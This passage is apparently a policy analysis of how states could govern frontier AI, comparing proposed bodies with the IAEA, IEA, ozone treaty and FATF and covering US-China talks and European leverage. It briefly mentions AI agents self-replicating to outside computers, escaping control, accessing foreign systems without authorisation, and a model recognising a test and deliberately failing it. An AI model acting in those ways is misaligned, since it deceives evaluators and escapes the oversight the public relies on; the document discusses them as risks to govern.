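No existing organisation could carry out such checks across borders. The Call for Control asks UN member states to explore creating one that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. Germany's Karsten Wildberger makes the same comparison.

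In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create it, TRT World reported. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that such a body could restrict deployment, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.

### Four kinds of institution

Researchers and campaigners have proposed four main kinds of body. The least demanding is a scientific panel, which reviews the evidence and reports what experts agree on. Governments accept such panels fairly readily because the reports don't oblige them to act. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose first report in 1990 contributed to the UN climate convention of 1992.

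A standards body writes minimum rules and may check whether national regulators apply them, as the UN aviation agency ICAO does. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists call for a body that brings together national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that every state requires developers to register their models, disclose certain information and respect tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger action. National authorities would still do most of the work, so the body could be small.

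An inspectorate would send its own people into laboratories and data centres, or direct national inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that sets a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would carry out audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

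The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, goes much further. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The institute calls its numbers best guesses that need more study. It suggests that a real treaty might leave them out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

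The fourth model is a joint laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes a "CERN for AI Safety" where countries would pool money and expertise. The letter also proposes global limits on training compute, to be lowered as methods improve.

A more radical version would make the joint laboratory the only place allowed to build frontier models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, argues that governments should reconsider such a monopoly. Monitoring one laboratory could be less invasive than inspecting many separate programmes, but states would give up some sovereignty and have to pay for the laboratory. The chips for the training run in the earlier example cost nearly $5bn, or about three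 years of CERN's budget.

| Model | What it produces | Power over developers | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports on the evidence | None | Climate panel | Governments can ignore it |
| Standards body | Minimum rules, audits of national regulators | Indirect, through national law | ICAO | Depends on national regulators' competence |
| Inspectorate | Findings on compliance | Access, and sometimes the power to stop work | IAEA | Needs the consent of the states that host developers |
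| Joint laboratory | Research or models | None, unless it has a monopoly | CERN | Cost, and competition with companies for staff |

The Call proposes a standards body with some features of an inspectorate, and a forum that can meet in an emergency. None of the four models necessarily includes such a forum.

### What the UN already has

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 for three-year terms. The experts serve in a personal capacity and include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. In July, after about three months' work, the panel published its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

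The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so they alone make many decisions about safeguards and release.

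These findings are a good argument for independent measurement, but the panel reviews existing research and cannot do the measuring itself. Its mandate also forbids it to recommend policies or consider military AI. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, supported its work with money or staff. The panel can respond faster than an annual report would allow. *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026) reports that it released a brief on the loss of human control on the day of the Call.

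Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The Dialogue includes countries that have no say elsewhere. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. But universal membership makes agreement harder. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

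Accascina, the former UN official, proposes that as a next step the UN set up a small permanent unit to evaluate models, using assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite developers to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and US governments to include the unit. Developers would gain a safety credential that 191 other states might trust.

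The unit would cost little, but getting access to new models would be a serious problem. The US government held up British testing in September and would probably be even more reluctant to let a UN unit with Chinese and Russian staff see new models.

### What the three powers require

A treaty that fixed the rules would be out of date before enough states had ratified it, so standards need regular updates through a faster procedure, such as ICAO's. Two thirds of ICAO's council can adopt a standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member states object within a set period. An AI body could use the same rule, and the institutes that test models could do most of the technical work.

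Verification is far more demanding. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, which only a treaty or the host state's law can give them. They also need expertise. IPS Journal quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". He was objecting to a global regulator, but his point is also a reason to give one enough money to hire engineers whom companies would pay several times as much. Compulsory contributions from all members would be safer than donations, but they don't remove political pressure. The United States, for example, pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget.

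Voting rules can let a country block inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, American and Russian officials settled problems in a commission that decided by consensus. The commission could therefore do nothing when Russia refused inspections in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. When a state demands a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Reports on a country's compliance need similar protection. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, members approve each report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it.

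Of the powers a new international body could have, convening states needs the fewest resources. The body would need only a few people who can understand a test result and call a meeting without asking permission. Deciding who should attend is harder. A former OECD chief of staff points out in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee on banking supervision works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Governments have no such common role for AI. One country might send a digital minister, another an intelligence official and a third a standards expert, and perhaps none of them could order a developer to do anything.

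The staff numbers in this table are rough guesses, with an assumed cost of €200,000 per person a year.

| Power | Mandate | Staff and yearly cost | Access | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Adopt and update technical rules | 75 people, €15m | Test methods and results | Two thirds adopt; a majority of states can reject |
| Enable verification | Inspect and report | 300 people, €60m plus equipment | Laboratories, data centres and logs | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters object |
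| Convene states | Declare a threshold crossed and call a meeting | 25 people, €5m | Confidential test results, at once | No vote needed to meet |

Even the total of €80m would be only about a fifth of the IAEA's regular budget of just over €400m, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### From a test result to a meeting of states

Suppose states have agreed on a threshold for self-replication. A model crosses the threshold if an agent built on it can copy the model to an outside computer and keep the copy running for a day. The test takes place on a simulated network, and the agent must succeed in at least 20% of runs.

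A national institute tests a new American model before release, and the agent succeeds in 9 of 30 runs, or 30%. The developer rightly objects that 30 runs prove little. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so the true rate could be below the threshold. A second institute then does 200 runs, and the agent succeeds in 60. The rate is still 30%, but the interval is now 24% to 37%, which is entirely above the threshold.

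States would have to fix the number of runs in advance. A model with a true success rate of 15% would reach 20% by luck in about 29% of tests with 30 runs, but in only about 3% of tests with 200. Larger tests reduce false alarms but take longer, and the developer might release the model in the meantime. States could therefore require the developer to pause the release and any wider internal use as soon as the model reaches 20% in the first test.

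Problems with measurement can prevent any of this from starting. The home government may deny foreign institutes access to the model, or the model may recognise the test and deliberately fail it. States may also never agree on a threshold. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments promised to work on identifying thresholds for severe risk, according to the Brussels think tank CFG, but the Call still specified none two years later.

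Someone then has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer would be judging its own work, and if member states vote, the home state can delay the vote or recruit allies to oppose the declaration. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974, avoids both problems by having its staff declare when oil supplies have fallen, or will fall, by 7%. A committee meets within 48 hours to check the figures and reports within another 48 hours, and the governing board meets within 48 hours of the report. Emergency measures then take effect within 15 days unless a special majority votes to stop or change them.

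An AI body could copy this procedure. The technical staff would declare that the threshold had been crossed, and states would meet within six days whether or not the home state agreed. The staff would need secure jobs, because the home state might threaten to cut their funding or have their director replaced.

The meeting's powers would depend on whether a treaty backed it. Without one, states could share the technical findings, ask the developer to wait, and strengthen the defences of their own hospitals and banks. Those with suitable laws, such as EU members, could keep the model off their markets. With a treaty, the meeting could also require the home state to impose safeguards or a pause. Only the home state can force the developer to obey, so the meeting could not enforce this requirement if the US government refused.

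The whole process would take about a month if the second test lasted ten days. That is fast enough for deciding on a release but far too slow for responding to an agent that has already escaped. Responding to an escape would require states to have the power to act immediately. The US government already has that power over American companies, but no international body has it.

### How the nuclear agency was founded

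The IAEA took more than a decade to found, and its founders began with a much more ambitious plan. The State Department published that plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire, most of the report was the work of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

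Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that inspections alone would fail. The same uranium and much of the same equipment serve both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to prove what a government intended. The group proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do harmless work, such as making isotopes for medicine. Opening a national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever the country intended, and other states would have time to react before that country produced a bomb.

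Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a revised plan to the UN in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first, and controls later. It also saw the plan as a way to make America's lead permanent. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

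Negotiations resumed with a smaller aim. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the major powers and distribute it for peaceful use. Eight Western countries, most of them uranium producers, drafted the first version of its statute, and the Soviet Union, India and others joined the talks later. The agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. At first it inspected only material and plants that were supplied through it or that states chose to submit. It gained general inspections in countries without nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, 24 years after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

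Several conditions made the agency possible. Only a few countries could supply uranium, reactors and enrichment technology, so they could make inspections a condition of sale. Governments owned or tightly controlled their nuclear programmes, so those that signed could do what they had agreed to. The treaty also offered states access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

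The IAEA is a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting other countries than for either of them opening its own laboratories. It never had to inspect American or Soviet weapons plants. The two governments mainly agreed to have it monitor everyone else, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Accascina draws encouragement from this history because, he writes, two rival powers also dominated the technology in 1953 and an agreement also looked impossible. But he overstates what they accepted when he writes that both concluded it was better to see what the other was doing.

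### Whether AI resembles nuclear energy

The comparison with uranium is strongest for chips. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) argues that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling raw materials and could do something similar for AI. The scientific panel's figures support this. ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia designs them. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its step in the supply chain, a level of dominance few nuclear suppliers ever reached.

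The nuclear comparison is weakest for finished models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI has uses in every sector and that anyone can download, copy and change many advanced models. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because states would struggle to control the technology's spread. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

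These positions conflict less than they seem to, because scarce chips matter while a developer trains a model, and easy copying matters only afterwards.

Private ownership makes less difference to regulation than it seems to. Homeland Security News Wire argues that regulation was more straightforward when states developed the technology themselves. But Accascina notes that after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, the White House also decided which hundred or so American institutions could use the most capable one. A government with that power could also make its companies admit inspectors, though it may not want to.

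The bargain is the hardest part to reproduce. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Lawfare, is one attempt. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to prevent outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Many countries would highly value guaranteed access to chips and the best models, although free models from China make the offer less attractive.

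The bargain also offers little to the two countries whose restraint matters most. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China invest so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. The Oxford researchers, who favour international control, reach a similar conclusion. They found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. States could give up nerve gas because they had other weapons, but nobody knows yet what would substitute for advanced AI.

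### An agency founded within about a year

Governments can move much faster when their aim is narrower, as they did in founding the International Energy Agency (IEA). In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut exports to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a joint response in December. Thirteen countries met in Washington in February 1974, and sixteen signed the founding agreement on 18 November, 13 months after the embargo began.

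The IEA's founders saved time in several ways. They did not need the oil producers' consent, because members' main duties were to store oil at home and share it in a crisis. They placed the agency inside the OECD, an existing organisation of industrial countries, and applied the agreement provisionally before their parliaments ratified it. They also went ahead without France, which joined only in 1992.

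The former OECD official in IPS Journal cites the IEA as proof that governments can act quickly if they start with what a body needs to do rather than with procedure. She would give an AI agency compulsory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism. The example is encouraging, but the IEA's founding depended on two things that AI governance lacks. The embargo hurt voters directly, through high prices and queues at petrol stations, while the break-ins of 2026 did little visible harm to the public. The United States also led the effort to found the IEA, but it now opposes a new agency for AI.

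The IEA's experience also shows the risk of fixed thresholds. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, oil prices more than doubled, but the general emergency system did not start because the shortage stayed below the threshold of 7% of the group's consumption. Members later agreed on more flexible procedures, and they released oil from their reserves together five times between 1991 and 2022. Members of an AI body would likewise need a way to call a meeting when something alarming happens that the agreed tests do not measure.

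### Extending the bodies that exist

Some lawyers think a new agency is unnecessary. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* describes their argument that general rules of international law already cover AI, so governments should clarify and apply these rules, as they did for submarines and cyberwar. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions instead of one agency, whether or not anybody plans it.

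Extending an existing body is quicker than founding one, but the body keeps its old limits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons published a report in March 2026 on how AI could make it easier to design harmful chemicals, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. The organisation consults industry and wants AI companies to engage with it, but it cannot make them hand over their test results, because its treaty binds states and does not mention AI models. Having several bodies with partial mandates can also leave nobody responsible, which is how the IPS Journal article describes the Security Council's debate in September.

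Existing bodies could take on some of the Call's tasks without a new treaty. The network of national testing institutes could turn its guides into common standards, and a few of its staff could call a meeting when a test result passes an agreed threshold. This would require only the permission of the ten member governments, but they include the United States. Inspections would still need a new agreement with the United States and China.

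## Cooperation when the United States or China stays out, and the example of the ozone treaty

American and Chinese officials are reluctant to cooperate for different reasons. The United States objects to any global regulator of AI. China says it wants global rules, but has reason to suspect that a shared slowdown in AI development would make America's lead permanent.

### Why the United States rejects global rules

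The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race for global dominance that the United States must win. It accuses international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it calls for exporting American systems to allies so they don't turn to Chinese ones. President Trump and his science adviser expressed the same position at the United Nations in September 2026.

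A serious argument behind this is that rules that slowed American developers while Chinese developers carried on would give the lead to a government that no Western regulator can influence. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in the hands of hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This argument is a reason to reject rules that bind only one side, but not rules that bind both or a warning system that slows nobody down.

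The same fear of losing to China limits Washington's cooperation with Europe. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in Riga on 11 September that he would support an AI partnership with Europe, but not regulation that stopped American companies from beating China, Sada El-Balad reported. In June he had told a forum in Brussels, "We're in an AI war with China", and complained about European attempts to "decouple" from American technology (TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*).

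Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In September he dismissed fears for human survival as a hoax, according to mitk.am. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence (SI), his term for AI, "may be too super". He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." Trump has evidently accepted that an agreement with China can serve American interests, but Europeans want global regulation, which an agreement between two governments would not provide.

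### What China proposes and what it suspects

Chinese documents are more supportive of global rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control and supports UN discussions on an international institution. It also opposes exclusive groups and unilateral restrictions on the AI supply chain, which is almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls. A safety framework that Chinese authorities revised in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI.

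China has also founded a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, according to Arab48 (2026). The agreement's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which would fit almost any national policy. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so a country can evidently support both.

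Beijing is harder to persuade to accept a slowdown. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The trade economist Cui Fan said that the United States seems to want joint management of risks while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The suspicion is reasonable, even though Global Times is a state newspaper. Bessent says openly that American laboratories must stay ahead, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan for atomic energy partly because it would have preserved an American lead.

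China's proposals have so far required it to give up little. Offering to let foreign testers examine unreleased Chinese models would be more persuasive than proposing another organisation.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the two sides. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also announced a separate channel for defusing serious incidents. Infocom reported that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not settle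 which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met by the end of November as planned. Bessent said that month that the two countries were still setting up the channel and expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

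Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. An army that let AI choose individual targets would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one. In its official summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the Shenzhen agreement nor the 2024 one included a way to check compliance.

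The incident channel could be useful sooner, but the two governments have to agree on what it is for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face break-in had hit a Chinese company, it would have required a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

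A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks too, because they take place within the trade consultations. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The channel connects only those two governments, so it would give Kenya no right to a warning if an AI agent from California disrupted a hospital in Nairobi.

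### Two models that disappeared in June

States without frontier developers learned in June 2026 how little control they have over the AI systems they use. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Infocom, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality.

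A plausible purpose of the order was to keep Mythos from foreign criminals. Anthropic had developed it to find weaknesses in software so that defenders could repair them, but security specialists thought it could also speed up attacks on banks. However, such a restriction also denies foreign banks the tool. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, concluded that Europe could not rely on the goodwill of partners who can cut off its access.

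This dependence may grow. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, WGCU reports. If he enforces that, more of the computers that serve foreign customers will be in the United States, where a single government order can apply to them all.

### What other states can do together

A coalition without the United States or China can still set terms for what its members buy, sell and connect to their networks, even though it cannot inspect laboratories in California or Shanghai.

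The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, and with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia the share rises to well over a quarter. These countries could all make sales of frontier models conditional on the same tests and incident reports. A developer would then have one set of rules to meet and more to lose by refusing. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its €20bn turnover, or €5bn, in these countries. A safety test that costs €50m is 1% of those sales, so the developer would clearly do better to pay for it than to leave. But it would leave rather than accept a delay that let rivals take more than a quarter of its worldwide business. The coalition can therefore use market access to get developers to run tests, report incidents and admit evaluators, but probably not to accept a long pause.

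The chip supply chain seems to offer stronger leverage. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply essential chemicals, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Together, these countries could in theory stop developers everywhere from expanding, but the US government could halt ASML's production in return, because the light source in ASML's best machines comes from San Diego. An embargo would also work slowly, because machines already in factories would continue to print chips. The Netherlands has used its position alongside the United States, by refusing to license sales of the most advanced machines to China. Using that position against the United States would be a very different risk. A more realistic step is for suppliers to report who buys machines and memory, which would help governments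 keep the register of chips that verification needs.

Governments are also large customers. If they bought AI together for hospitals, tax offices and armies, their contracts could require early notice of withdrawal, prompt incident reports and access for testers. The European Commission proposed in June to reserve the most sensitive public contracts for European suppliers, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : Washington appelle l'Europe à choisir le camp des États-Unis*. Safety conditions would be easier to defend than a preference for European suppliers, because an American company could meet them. However, no contract would have kept Mythos running in June, since a company cannot deliver what its government forbids. Contracts had already failed to guarantee the EU's supply of Covid vaccines in the first quarter of 2021, when AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million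 of the 120 million doses the EU expected from it.

Of the forms of cooperation, shared testing needs the least permission from the United States or China. Anyone can download and examine China's open models without Beijing's approval, and the coalition can test American products once they are on sale. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation in testing new models, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*. Without American consent, though, members would often discover a dangerous new ability only after attackers also had access to it.

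### Europe's leverage and its dependence

The EU depends on foreign companies for more than four fifths of its digital technology, according to a Commission figure that TAG24 quotes. European officials fear that Trump could cut off American cloud services. A ban on American models would hurt European businesses before it hurt the models' developers.

American retaliation is a realistic prospect. In December 2025 the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept applying its digital rules to American firms. A 2023 law allows the EU to respond to economic pressure by restricting trade in services and access to public contracts, but member states with more to lose will hesitate to use it.

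Washington also wants something from Europe. In November it tried to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). They could offer to join if European and British testers are guaranteed access to new models. That bargain seems more promising than a threat to close the market, which Europe would find painful to carry out.

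### How the ozone treaty dealt with free riders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that started with some countries and drew in the rest. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer protects every country, including any that keeps using CFCs, so each government had an incentive to let others bear the cost of giving them up.

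The Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This meant that no country had to restrain itself while most of its competitors did nothing. Once the treaty was in force, in 1989, its trade rules put pressure on other countries to join, because staying out became more expensive with each new member. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, and they restricted imports of products that contained CFCs.

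A simple calculation shows why the size of the group matters. Let $c$ be the yearly cost to a country of joining and $b$ the benefit it gets from its own restraint. If it stays out, it loses trade worth $mL$, where $m$ is the members' share of the world market and $L$ is the loss if everybody else belonged. It enjoys the benefits of other countries' restraint either way, so joining pays when

$$m>\frac{c-b}{L}$$

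The table applies this to AI with invented figures, and assumes that $L$ is €6bn a year.

| What members must do | Cost $c$ | Own benefit $b$ | Market share at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models and report incidents | €1bn | €0.4bn | Above 10% |
| Meet costly safety rules | €5bn | €2bn | Above 50% |
| Meet the same rules, with €1.5bn a year from a common fund | €3.5bn | €2bn | Above 25% |
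| Pause development while a rival power continues | €60bn | €10bn | No share is enough |
| Pause development while the rival pauses too | €12bn | €10bn | Above 33% |

When safety rules are costly, no country wants to join a small group that adopts them, but once members make up more than half the market, the others have reason to follow. A treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have joined gets them past that point together.

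The Protocol also provides a precedent for the common fund. China and India saw little reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The original limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, since they only required members to halve CFC use by 1998. But members review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. Such a decision binds the minority too, without a new round of ratification. In 1990 members decided to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every UN member state now belongs to the Protocol.

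### Pressure by list

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on non-member countries without relying on a treaty. It writes standards, sends experts from other countries to examine how governments apply them, and publicly names governments with serious gaps. Countries that have promised to improve go on a "grey list", while North Korea and Iran are on a harsher one.

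The Task Force cannot fine a listed country, but banks examine its transactions more closely or avoid them. In a 2021 IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a grey listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Pakistan spent more than four years on the list and changed its laws to get off it.

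The Financial Action Task Force's lists work because almost every bank needs dollars and euros, and they work much less well against the countries that issue those currencies. In 2016 examiners gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the Task Force never put it on a list.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) draws on this model to propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state's regulator enforced them, much as the aviation agency ICAO does. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions the specialised chips that AI needs. The proposal leaves out military AI,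 which makes it easier for states to accept.

Certification would keep the organisation small, and national regulators would do most of the work that requires access to companies' secrets. Certification would probably attract many middle-sized countries that want chips and customers. Refusing to certify the United States would be difficult, because members would then have to stop importing goods designed with the help of American AI, which could include much of what they buy. A narrower penalty would be more credible. Members could keep models from uncertified jurisdictions out of power grids, hospitals and banks' core systems, and allow them elsewhere.

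### Where the comparison with ozone fails

Manufacturers could replace CFCs. Substitutes were not ready for every use in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them and had supported international limits since 1986. The United States led the negotiations, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21bn and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part. For the most important member, $b$ was far larger than $c$, so it needed no trade pressure to act.

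A government that fears a rival's AI has no substitute for developing its own. If it paused development alone, it might permanently lose a military and economic lead, and no loss of trade with smaller countries would outweigh that. The last two rows of the table differ only in what the rival does. Adding more countries to a coalition cannot change the government's decision, but an agreement between the United States and China could.

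The entry threshold would therefore have to work differently. The United States has three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could meet a two-thirds rule based on computing power by itself, and other states could not meet the rule without it. It would be better for limits on training to take effect only when the United States and China have both ratified them. Neither would then risk restraining itself alone, though either could block the limits forever. Other states should put measures that don't require the two powers, such as sharing tests and warnings, into a separate agreement that can take effect without them.

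Enforcement is also harder for AI than for CFCs. Customs officers can seize a cylinder of CFCs, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and free Chinese models are already on computers around the world. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, but no instrument detects a secret training run that way. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned type of CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China.

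The ozone treaty is a better guide to safety measures than to a pause. It required manufacturers to change how they made refrigerators, and a rule on isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown would require developers to change how they run agents. Such changes cost money, but companies still have a product to sell.

### Britain's G20 plan as a test

Britain will soon find out how much the United States and China will accept. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he proposes that people keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and AI benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected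 to publish draft technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, which gives the plan an advantage over the Paris Declaration. But the G20 decides by consensus and cannot bind its members, so the United States or China could block the Compact, or sign it and do little.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 set up small working groups to agree principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). This produced quick results. Leaders first met in November 2008, and by April 2009 had agreed to create the Financial Stability Board and threatened tax havens with sanctions. The OECD published a blacklist of four countries on the day of the April summit, and all four promised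 to cooperate within five days. But in 2008 every member was losing money, and the United States was helping to lead the response.

The harm from AI has been less obvious, although this may be changing. Burnham told members of parliament on 30 November that British authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. One of the attacks he attributes partly to AI forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also conceded that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

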